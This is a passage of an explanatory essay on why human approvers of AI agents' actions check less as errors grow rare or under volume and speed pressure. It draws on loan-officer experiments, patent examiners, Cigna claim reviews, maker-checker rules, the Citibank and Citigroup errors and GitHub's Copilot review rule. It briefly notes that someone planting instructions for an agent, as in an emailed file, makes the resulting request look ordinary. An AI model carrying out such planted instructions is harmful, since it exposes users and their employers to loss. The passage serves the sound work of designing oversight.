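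The recruiters with the perfect AI did best, and both imperfect systems gave better results on average than having no AI. The experiment therefore doesn't support making AI worse as a general policy. It also compared error rates of 15% and 25%, far above the rate of bad requests that most approvers probably face. At those rates, checking was still worthwhile for many recruiters. When one request in 1,000 is bad, doubling the agent's error rate might not change anyone's behaviour.

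### Visible effort and recognisable errors

Software can record how long an approver had a request open and whether they looked at the script behind a command, whereas in the pay models a company cannot observe effort. Dell'Acqua similarly counted recruiters' clicks and timed their decisions. In Huang and colleagues' model, more workers check the AI's output when the company can see checking and rewards it. Such a reward would not shrink as the AI improved, because it would not depend on finding an error.

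However, these records are only indirect evidence of attention. An approver who knows that the company logs reading time can leave a file open and look at something else. Logs are probably most useful for showing that an approver did not review something carefully, for example when someone approves a long code change in two seconds.

The inequality also assumes that every request is equally likely to be bad, but an approver can often spot the riskier kinds at a glance. Suppose one request in 10,000 is bad, but 90% of the bad ones are among the 1% of requests that delete files or send data outside the company. About one in 111 of those risky requests is bad. With the same $2 checks, an approver would need about $444 at stake to make checking them worthwhile, compared with $40,000 for requests in general. Checking only this group would catch 45% of all bad requests for 1% of the effort. About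 one in 99,000 of the remaining requests would be bad, so even a company facing a $50,000 loss would not want anyone to spend $2 checking each one.

There is a strong case that oversight need not become unaffordable as AI improves, and Bastani and Cachon's own work supports it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that companies benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which work to check. Agarwal and colleagues likewise find that, in their setting, it is best to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones. Cachon also argues for making inspection quicker. If a check takes half the effort, the approver needs only half as much at stake to make checking worthwhile.

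Sorting works less well when bad requests resemble good ones. The email with report.csv attached looked ordinary, and someone who plants instructions for an agent has a strong incentive to make the resulting request look ordinary too. The approver must also be attentive enough to recognise a risky type, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

### Pride, reputation and the user's own losses

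Money affects how people use AI advice. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 participants to identify objects in distorted images with an AI's help, for at most £1.80 each. Some could earn a few pence extra by solving an image themselves when the AI was unsure. They performed better than participants on ordinary pay and relied on the AI less when it was wrong. When the bonus applied to every image, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. But an image task carries little professional meaning, so the study may overstate how much pay matters to an experienced engineer.

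People also check without a financial reason. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues had no money at stake in catching bad requests, yet they stopped about half of them. If pay were the only motive, the inequality would predict no checking. Those participants may have wanted to do the task well, or the short displays may have been so easy to read that checking took almost no effort.

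Professional pride can motivate checking in different ways, and not all of them weaken as agents improve. An engineer who takes pride in catching mistakes gets less satisfaction from checking as mistakes become rare. One who would be ashamed to sign something unread has a reason to check every request, however reliable the agent is. Avoiding that shame in effect lowers the cost of checking. If it is worth more than $2 per request to the approver in the example, they will check everything, and the company has no incentive problem to solve.

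Pride of this kind may be hard to sustain over hundreds of similar prompts. Gans points out in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that workers give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy. An engineer might spend extra time reviewing an interesting design, but is unlikely to put much voluntary effort into approving the day's fortieth file search. Holstein and colleagues also cite evidence that working with AI can reduce people's intrinsic motivation, which would weaken pride when a company relies on it most.

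As errors become rarer, catching one could do more for an approver's reputation, because colleagues remember the person who stopped the one disaster of the year. The approver's gain from each catch would have to rise tenfold to offset a tenfold fall in the error rate. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision maker who prefers the AI to be wrong, either because this affirms their own superiority or because it lets them share the blame. Concern for reputation can therefore lead an approver to search harder for errors, to look better than the AI, or less hard, because they can share the blame for missed errors with it. The approver may worry more about seeming slow than about either outperforming the AI or being blamed.

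The argument changes most for users who bear their own losses. If an agent could destroy $50,000 worth of a freelance developer's own work, the developer has the same stake as the company in the earlier example, so a $2 check is worthwhile even if only one request in 10,000 is bad. The contracting paradox does not arise because nobody has to pay the developer to check.

The same user may have much less to lose on an ordinary day. If a bad command would cost them $200 of work to restore files from a backup, a $2 check that reveals half of bad commands is worth making only when more than one command in 50 is bad. Below that rate, a user who clicks through prompts may be making a reasonable choice about their own property. But when the agent can also reach an employer's database or customers' records, the user's $200 leaves out most of the damage, which falls on others.

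## Targets for volume and speed

Employers often give approvers a throughput target, a goal or reward for how many cases they decide or how fast they decide them. Such a target can discourage checking by reducing what an approver gains from catching a bad request or by penalizing the time spent looking for one. Researchers have measured these effects in bank lending and patent examination, and journalists have described similar pressure on doctors who review insurance claims.

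### Rewarding one answer and limiting time

A reward for volume can make one answer pay more than the other. A loan officer on commission, for example, earns money for each loan approved and nothing for a refusal. Suppose a bad approval would cost an approver $10 in later trouble, and a refusal costs nothing. With a $1 bonus per approval, the approver gains on average by approving any request with less than a 10% chance of being bad. A $2 bonus raises that limit to 20%. The approver could read every request as closely as before and still approve more of them, both good and bad.

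A short time allowance discourages scrutiny. If a reviewer has four minutes per case, spending longer on one file means spending less on another or losing standing with the employer. The reviewer is rewarded equally for approving and rejecting, but decides with less information and is worse at telling good requests from bad ones.

Some volume targets in effect limit the time spent on each case. A reviewer who earns a bonus for every case decided, whatever the decision, has a strong reason to hurry but no direct reason to prefer approval. A claims department that counts closed cases creates this incentive, whereas a team that counts merged pull requests rewards approval.

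A large enough reward for approval can also reduce scrutiny, because approvers have no reason to read a file if they would approve it regardless of its contents.

### Paying for approvals

The clearest evidence on rewards comes from an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, to decide on real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session had six files: four sound loans, one that had gone bad and one application the lender had rejected. The researchers randomly varied how they paid the officers over about 14,370 decisions.

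The baseline contract paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, 10 for declining an application and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted. A volume contract paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. A stricter contract paid for approving loans that performed and deducted money for approving loans that defaulted. The typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour in their ordinary job.

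The volume contract raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, from 71% under the baseline. Officers approved more good loans but also many more bad ones, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan. They did not open significantly fewer sections of the files. This is consistent with the reward changing their decisions more than how much they read, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop in reading.

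Officers on the volume contract also inflated the credit risk scores they gave applicants, although they knew that the scores did not affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment would never review them. The scores rose by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the detailed results and 0.3 according to the paper's introduction. The officers may have noticed fewer warning signs, worried about approving a loan they had rated badly, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. Whatever the reason, a bank that relied on these scores would have underestimated the risk it was taking.

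Penalising defaults increased scrutiny. Officers on the stricter contract opened 0.4 more sections per file, against an average of about five. When they had to pay 3 rupees for most sections, they opened about one more than officers on the baseline contract. They were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had gone bad, while their overall approval rate fell by less than four points. Only one file in six was such a loan, so refusing another 11% of them would alone lower the overall approval rate by less than two points. A manager who watched only that rate could easily have missed the improvement.

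Delaying payment weakened the effect. In the sessions with paid sections, officers on the stricter contract bought about 1.2 more sections than those on the baseline contract when they received their earnings immediately, but about 0.5 fewer when they had to wait 90 days. This is a problem for employers who want to penalise bad approvals, because the damage often takes months to appear.

Officers at the 75th percentile of effort also opened about 45% more sections than those at the 25th, a much larger gap than the stricter contract produced when reading was free. Under the volume contract, officers refused about a fifth of files, although an officer interested only in money would have approved every one. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers refused files out of concern for their own careers and reputations.

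Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a similar scheme with real borrowers, a 2005 pilot at a large American bank. The bank cut the fixed salaries of about half its small-business loan officers in New England by 20% and added a monthly bonus. The other officers stayed on fixed salaries. The bonus depended on a performance measure that gave 50% weight to the total amount lent, 25% to the number of loans and 25% to the speed of decisions.

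The number of approved loans rose by 28%, and the share that defaulted rose by 24%, from roughly 4.2% to 5.2%. Together, these imply about 59% more defaulted loans, if the number of loans issued grew in line with approvals. The officers approved more of the applications they already had and lent larger amounts, but they did not attract more or better applicants. They lent more than the borrower had requested in 17% of cases, compared with 3% among the other officers. These oversized loans explained about half the rise in the default rate, so approving the wrong applicants was not the only source of harm.

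The bank had some safeguards. Officers lost the bonus if later reviews found unsatisfactory work on more than 5% of their approvals, and a branch manager whose pay did not depend on the bonus took part in each decision. But the newly approved applicants had credit scores as good as everyone else's. According to Agarwal and Ben-David, the bank approved applications that looked good on paper even when the officer's wider impression was unfavourable, so a reviewer who checked the paperwork afterwards might have found little wrong.

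The pilot covered the officers on one of two personnel computer systems left over from an earlier merger, so assignment was not random. But the two groups had similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, and Agarwal and Ben-David compared how each changed the following year, so an existing difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the results. However, the bank also told officers in the pilot to go out and find business, which makes the pilot a less precise test of approval incentives than the Indian experiment. The pilot also doesn't show what the reward for speed did on its own. Decisions became only about three days faster, against a usual wait of about 40 days, so the officers probably responded mainly to the rewards for lending more.

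### Cutting the time for each case

Patent examiners provide better evidence about time pressure. Examiners at the US Patent Office search earlier patents and publications to judge whether an invention is new and not obvious. The average application gets 19 hours of an examiner's time, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014). Each time an examiner moves up a pay grade, the office cuts the hours allowed per application by roughly 10% to 15%.

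Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to estimate the effect of time. With data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners, they compared examiners with themselves at lower grades, because differences between senior and junior examiners might reflect who stays and wins promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner should not receive better ones. Examiners also spend different lengths of time in each grade, which helps to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

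| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, simple tools | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with some signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
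| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted a larger share of patent applications after each promotion. The share rose by 9 to 19 percentage points from the lowest grade to the highest, depending on the method. The office granted 68% of applications overall.

A rising grant rate does not prove that scrutiny fell, since the extra patents might have been deserved. But examiners also relied less on obviousness as a reason for rejection, which takes especially long to establish because they may have to piece together several earlier documents. They themselves found a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. The evidence that quality fell is mixed. Owners were less likely to renew patents that examiners had granted at higher grades, but later inventors cited those patents about as often as ones granted at lower grades.

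Experience does not explain the pattern well, because grant rates jumped at promotion but tended to fall as examiners spent more years in the same grade. After nine years in grade 14, examiners' grant rate was about seven percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners can get raises within a grade and their grant rates did not climb steadily with those raises.

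Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher grant rates. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off more of their own decisions, and they account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points in the final column. Frakes and Wasserman argue that an examiner who only wanted to avoid work would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. They also point out that grant rates rose at earlier promotions, which did not formally change supervision. Those promotions cut the hours by about 39% and raised the grant rate by five points after adjustment for experience. Five points is therefore a more cautious estimate of the effect of having less time, although supervisors may also have informally relaxed their checks at those grades.

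### Signing a denial that someone else prepared

At the health insurer Cigna, the quick answer appears to have been to deny the claim. A 2023 investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test or treatment, the software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those Cigna would pay for. If it was not, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review denials on medical grounds.

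ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard listing how many of these cases each had handled.

Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) describes the system as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and says the review happens after treatment, so it cannot stop a patient from receiving care. According to Cigna, the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, and most patients owe nothing extra if the claim stays rejected. Cigna also says its own doctors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive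 to deny them.

The software matched codes to a list, which is an algorithm in the broad sense, but nobody has shown that it learned from data or made predictions. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to AI advice. It also may not be mainly about incentives. If the doctors saw no patient records, as the former employees said, rewarding accuracy would not have given them anything more to examine.

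*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a second investigation, describes a more ordinary kind of time pressure through the experience of Dr Debby Day, who reviewed cases at Cigna for more than 15 years. Nurses could approve payment themselves, so she mostly saw cases that they had marked for denial or were unsure about. Cigna gave more than 70 doctors a monthly dashboard that set a time for each kind of case. In early 2022, it allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and between two and five minutes for most drug requests.

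Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the dashboard. It multiplies the number of cases by the minutes allotted to each and divides by the time worked. By this formula, a doctor who worked eight hours on cases allotted four minutes each would need to decide 84 of them, or one every 5.7 minutes, to score 70%. A doctor who spent eight minutes on each of these cases would score 50%. In 2020, Cigna told Day to reach at least 70% or risk losing her job.

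The formula rewards speed and counts approvals and denials equally. But Day said the way to keep up was to "deny, deny, deny", because a doctor could paste in the denial a nurse had already written. She and another former Cigna doctor said colleagues called this "click and close". Day described mistakes that a hurried doctor could have missed, such as a nurse's recommendation to refuse a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip.

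Cigna replied that approving every claim would be far quicker, since a denial requires a closer look at the clinical evidence, a letter and possibly a call to the patient's doctor. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or on how long they spent on cases. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager told her that the number of cases she handled was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

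Neither side has published how long doctors spent on approvals and denials. A fair comparison would use cases that nurses had already marked for denial. A doctor who wants to justify overruling a nurse has to find the mistake first, though approving every claim without reading it might well be quickest. Day said that when she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, nobody would tell her. Without such a figure, her managers could see how much extra time she took but not its benefit.

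naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, allegedly set its staff a target for agreeing with software. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation by comparing them with past patients. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, staff had a reason to follow the estimate even when they had plenty of time to scrutinise it and knew it was wrong.

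Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the tool replaced individual review by professionals. UnitedHealth told Twin Cities Business, in *UnitedHealth Group Used AI to Deny Coverage, Lawsuit Alleges*, that it follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan and that the suit has no merit. The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate also comes from the suit. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

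No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. A federal judge in Minnesota let part of the case continue in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records about whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment. The two sides were still arguing in August over whether the company could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). A judge in California has also let part of a separate suit against Cigna over PXDX proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025).

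### Whether pressure favours the answer that needs no justification

When hurried, patent examiners grant patents, Cigna doctors reportedly deny claims, and users of AI agents probably approve the agent's actions. In each case, the answer they give needs less justification than the alternative.

| Approver | Easier answer | Work involved in the other answer | Evidence that time pressure makes the easier answer more common |
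|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Grant | Find and explain a legal ground for rejection | Same examiners compared before and after cuts in their hours |
| Cigna doctor with a PXDX batch | Deny | Take the claim out of the batch and examine it | Company records and former employees' accounts, with no comparison group |
| Cigna doctor with a nurse's draft | Deny, according to Day | Find the nurse's mistake and justify payment | Former doctors' accounts, which Cigna disputes |
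| User answering an agent's prompt | Approve | Work out what is wrong and redirect the agent | No direct test |

The strongest support is Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal must grant the patent. When examiners had less time, they cut back most on the kind of rejection that took longest to justify.

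Cigna's history offers a different kind of support, because the company changed the easier answer from payment to denial. According to ProPublica, processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. PXDX made denials cheap. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review when it considered adding the test to the list. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year, and it went ahead. However, this was the company's decision about its costs, not a response by individual doctors to a deadline.

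The generalisation applies better to time allowances than to rewards. The loan officers in Cole and colleagues' study approved more loans because approvals paid more, and a bonus for refusals could presumably have led them to refuse more. People may choose the answer that takes more work if the reward is large enough.

Approvers can still choose the harder answer when it gives them something they want. Refusing a plan in Claude Code takes some explaining but can lead to better work, and users do it often, though they might refuse fewer plans when hurried.

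A rival explanation is that hurried people choose the answer least likely to create more work for them later. A patent applicant can dispute a rejection, which gives the examiner more work, but a grant closes the case. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. An AI agent may submit another request if the first is denied, whereas approval lets it continue. Both explanations predict the same answer in all these settings, so the evidence cannot distinguish between them.

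A company could use its own agents to test whether hurried approvers mainly want to avoid justifying their decisions or to avoid further requests. It could ask some approvers for a one-sentence reason whenever they say yes, and others for one whenever they say no. If they mainly want to avoid giving reasons, the first group should refuse more often than the second. If they mainly want to avoid further requests, both groups should keep saying yes, unless writing the reason takes longer than dealing with the agent's next attempt.

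Software can also make refusing easier than approving. In one version of the AWS approval process, the system blocks an action if nobody responds in time. An overworked reviewer who ignores the queue therefore refuses every request, including the good ones. That may be safer than approving everything, but the reviewer still hasn't checked any of the requests.

### What does not carry over to agent approvers

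No published experiment seems to have varied agent approvers' volume rewards or time allowances and measured how many bad requests they catch. The older studies support the direction of the effects, but the effect sizes they report are a poor guide to the sizes for agent approvers.

Approvers paid to clear a queue of agents' cases most resemble patent examiners and Cigna's doctors. An employer can set their minutes per case and count the cases they finish. People who answer prompts from their own agents usually have no quota, although a deadline can have a similar effect. Some may face a weaker reward for volume if their employer sets targets for using AI.

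Approval rates also have less room to rise in agent deployments than in lending. Cole and colleagues' loan officers could go from approving 71% of applications to 79%, but Claude Code users already approve 97% of prompts. The careful approver described earlier refused 300 of 10,000 requests and caught 90 of the 100 bad ones. If a bonus persuaded that approver to accept everything, the approval rate would rise by only three points, but bad approvals would increase from 10 to 100. A small change in the approval rate could therefore hide a much larger loss of scrutiny than the loan studies found.

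The time involved is also very different. A patent examiner whose allowance falls from 20 hours to 10 can still read the application and do some searching. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with a short prompt. Halving that might leave too little time to read the request, or might make no difference to someone who was not reading it.

Employers would also find it harder to copy the stricter contract that worked for the loan officers. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, and the American bank noticed its rising defaults and ended the pilot after about a year. A company may never find out that an agent sent the wrong file to an auditor, so it cannot reliably penalise the person who approved the action.

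Even if the company discovered every bad approval, it would probably need far larger penalties than those in the Indian experiment, where one file in six was a loan that had gone bad. If only one agent request in 1,000 were bad, the penalty would have to be about 167 times as large to give the approver the same reason to check.

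## Maker-checker: two people responsible for one decision

A company can require a second person's consent instead of changing one approver's rewards. Banks do this with payments, under the maker-checker rule. One employee, the maker, enters the payee, the amount and the account. The system stores the payment without sending it. A different employee, the checker, compares the entry with the original instruction and either releases the money or sends the entry back.

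The maker-checker rule is meant to stop fraud and catch mistakes. Stopping fraud requires independent people, because an employee who wants to pay company money to a friend has to deceive or recruit the checker, which is harder if the two have no interest in common. Catching mistakes requires independent effort, meaning that the checker works out what the payment should be instead of trusting that the maker already has. A married couple who each verified every figure would catch most typing errors but offer little protection against theft. If the two were strangers and the second always accepted the first's work, theft would be harder, but they would catch no more errors than one person.

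### How the gain from a second check shrinks

Suppose that each of two people misses 20% of bad payments. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 20% of what the first let through, so only 4% of bad payments go out. The gain is smaller if the second person passes some payments on trust:

| Share of payments the second person passes without looking | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|
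| None | 4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 18.4% |
| All | 20% |

The first person may also take less care, knowing that someone else will look. If each of them misses 45% of bad payments instead of 20%, the pair lets through about 20%, the same as one careful person working alone.

Shared blind spots can do similar damage even if both people check carefully. Out of 100 bad payments, 15 might look entirely correct on the screen, and each person might miss those plus another five by chance. Each person alone would miss 20%, but the two together would still miss just over 15%, because the second check almost never catches a payment that looks correct.

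Both people also have less to gain from checking than a lone approver would. In the earlier example, where one request in 1,000 is bad and a $2 check reveals half of the bad ones, an approver needs $4,000 at stake to make checking worthwhile. If a first approver has already refused 80% of the bad requests, only about one in 5,000 of the remaining requests is bad, so a second approver needs $20,000 at stake. The first approver has less to lose from a lapse, since the second may catch the error before it does harm. But the first might be more careful to avoid the embarrassment of having a colleague find a mistake.

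Adding still more people can make the check less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that if each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, two or three people do better than one, but a large enough crew does worse. For example, if one person catches 80% of errors and each extra person takes 15 percentage points off everyone's catch rate, two people together catch 88%, four catch 82% and five catch 67%.

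### Experiments on shared checking

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for putting less effort into a shared task. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have looked for it in a series of experiments on double checks.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated system by opening the raw readings behind its decisions. On average, people who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, while those who believed that they shared the task with a partner and that only the team's result would count checked 85. Pairs checked 125 different decisions between them, which was not a statistically significant improvement on one person, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest gain. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether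 they caught errors.

A later study, Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for people to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as a pair they did no better than one person. Those who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

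The feedback result is good evidence that incentives were at least part of the problem, because people did better when they expected someone to assess their individual work. Such feedback may be harder to use outside a laboratory, where an employer often doesn't know which requests were bad.

In banking and code review, people usually check one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises a 2022 study of this arrangement by Cymek and Manzey, again in a simulated chemical plant where participants had other tasks to do. When the second person could not see the first person's results, neither person checked less. When the second person could see the results of a partner who made few errors, the second person checked less and missed more defects than people working alone, and did not put the saved effort into their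 other tasks. Even so, the pairs found more defects than one person did.

Cymek's 2024 follow-up complicates the earlier finding. Participants searched blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a letter E, and this time they had no other tasks. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone.

In a second experiment, the second inspector saw the marks of a supposed partner, who marked every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than first inspectors (8.9 seconds) but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms.

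Cymek suggests that second inspectors did not loaf this time because they had no competing tasks. If that is right, a developer who reviews a colleague's pull request between other jobs is more likely to loaf than someone employed only to review. The first inspectors knew a partner would see their marks, and they spent longer on each image than people working alone. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits the idea that people take more care when a colleague will see their mistakes.

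The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards they believed a robot arm had already inspected. The robot marked defects correctly for the first three quarters of the session, then left five unmarked in the last quarter. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. A company that logged only review time would have seen little difference between them.

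The students who worked with the robot may have stopped expecting to find defects, which could explain the result instead of shared responsibility. They reported feeling responsible for the task. By the last quarter, they had gone through 240 boards without seeing the robot miss a defect, while the students working alone had been finding defects throughout. An approver who works with a reliable agent is in much the same position, so the result is relevant whatever the cause. But if low expectations were the cause, making one person solely responsible might not help.

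The second check was still worth having, even though social loafing weakened it. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who checked after it found about two-thirds of the other five. Together they missed about 2% of the defects, while students working alone missed about 20%.

### Two people can share a dishonest interest

Researchers have less evidence on whether a second person prevents dishonesty. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the side offering the bribe in an experimental bribery game. It had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Both people were on the briber's side, so the experiment is not a good test of a checker who has nothing to gain from the bribe. But it suggests that adding a second person is not enough if both want the same outcome.

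A checker with different incentives may not be enough either. At the American bank that paid loan officers for volume, a branch manager outside the bonus scheme took part in every decision, and the default rate still rose.

### Three approvers and the Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send interest to the lenders on a loan it administered for the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the full amount Revlon still owed, three years before the loan was due. Three people had approved the payment, as the bank's "six-eye" procedure required.

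*In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains how this happened. In Citibank's software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. The software sent payments out of the bank by default, so the bank's manual told staff to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL.

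The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only PRINCIPAL. He emailed the checker, a team manager at the same contractor, that the principal was going to the internal account. The checker reviewed the transaction, agreed and passed the same description to the final approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three wrongly believed filling in that field alone was enough.

The main problem was a lack of information. All three people missed the same thing, so the second and third checks added little, however conscientious the approvers were. The emails described what the maker intended, not what the software would do. A summary showing that roughly $894 million was about to leave the bank would have let a checker compare that amount with the much smaller interest payment.

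Stronger incentives might have helped a little, since the correct instructions were in the manual and looking them up would have taken some effort. But people seldom look up a rule they are sure they already know. A bonus for catching errors would have worked only if it had made one of the three doubt a setting that looked right to all of them.

The procedure may still have protected well against theft, because a dishonest employee would have had to fool or recruit two colleagues. Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back, but some of the lenders' managers refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but the appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022.

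### The 2022 trading error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. As the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes the events, the trader answered all the warnings alone.

The first pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed most of them with one click. Automatic limits that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked OK on a final pop-up to confirm the remaining total of about $196 billion. The system sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed something was wrong and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. The firm lost $48 million.

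The screens were badly designed. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, criticises warnings that traders could easily click through. A data feed was also missing, so the field the trader used to check the basket's value showed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended amount. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure for the same reason.

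But the final pop-up did display the total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, so poor screen design cannot explain the whole failure. Weak incentives are not an obvious explanation either, because the trader had nothing to gain from a sale of that size and a great deal to lose. A habit of clicking through warnings seems more likely, though this is a guess about the trader's behavior that morning.

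Other staff were supposed to monitor orders after traders released them, and incentives may have mattered more here. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, and a desk that mainly served outside clients was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but escalated none. It was busy answering clients' questions about a sudden fall in the market and did not at first connect the fall with an order from its own firm. People who cover for another team will often put their usual work first, especially if their managers judge them on it.

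A third team also monitored trading, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Rewarding the team for vigilance would not have fixed this part of the problem, because the team never saw those alerts.

According to the FCA, an automatic limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and the London business added one within two weeks of the error. The FCA and the PRA fined the business about £62 million in total. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls, although the firm had fixed most of the problems its own auditors had found.

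A second approver might have caught the trading error, because anyone who read the amount would have seen that it was absurd. At Revlon's bank, a third approver made no difference. How much another approver helps depends partly on whether the mistake is visible, but a limit on the total would have stopped the trading error even if nobody was paying attention.

### When the person who set the task approves it

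A permission prompt resembles maker-checker, with the agent as maker and the user as checker, but it offers little protection against a dishonest user because the agent is working towards that user's own goal. Someone who wants to send customer records to a friend can ask an agent to prepare the email and then approve it. The agent might refuse, or another control might block the email, but asking the same user for permission adds no protection.

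The prompt is more useful for catching mistakes. The user knows what they meant, so they are well placed to notice when the agent has misunderstood. They are less likely to notice a mistake in their own instructions. If Citigroup's trader had told an agent to sell 58 million units, the agent's request would have contained the number the trader expected.

A second person could catch both kinds of error, but would first have to learn what the user was trying to do. Asking a colleague to answer dozens of prompts in a session would also interrupt two people instead of one. It is more practical to bring in the second person for a few dangerous actions, or at the end of the job, when the agent submits a pull request.

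GitHub's rule for its Copilot agent, described earlier, separates maker from checker at the pull request. The developer who asked for the work can still approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the number required to merge. During the agent's public preview, GitHub did not let that developer approve the work at all. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that the restriction "ensures an independent review before merge". Without it, a developer could ask Copilot for a change and then approve it as if a colleague had written it, defeating the project's review requirement.

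The restriction has no effect in projects that don't require approvals. In projects that do, it ensures that a second person approves the change, but that colleague may do so without reading it.

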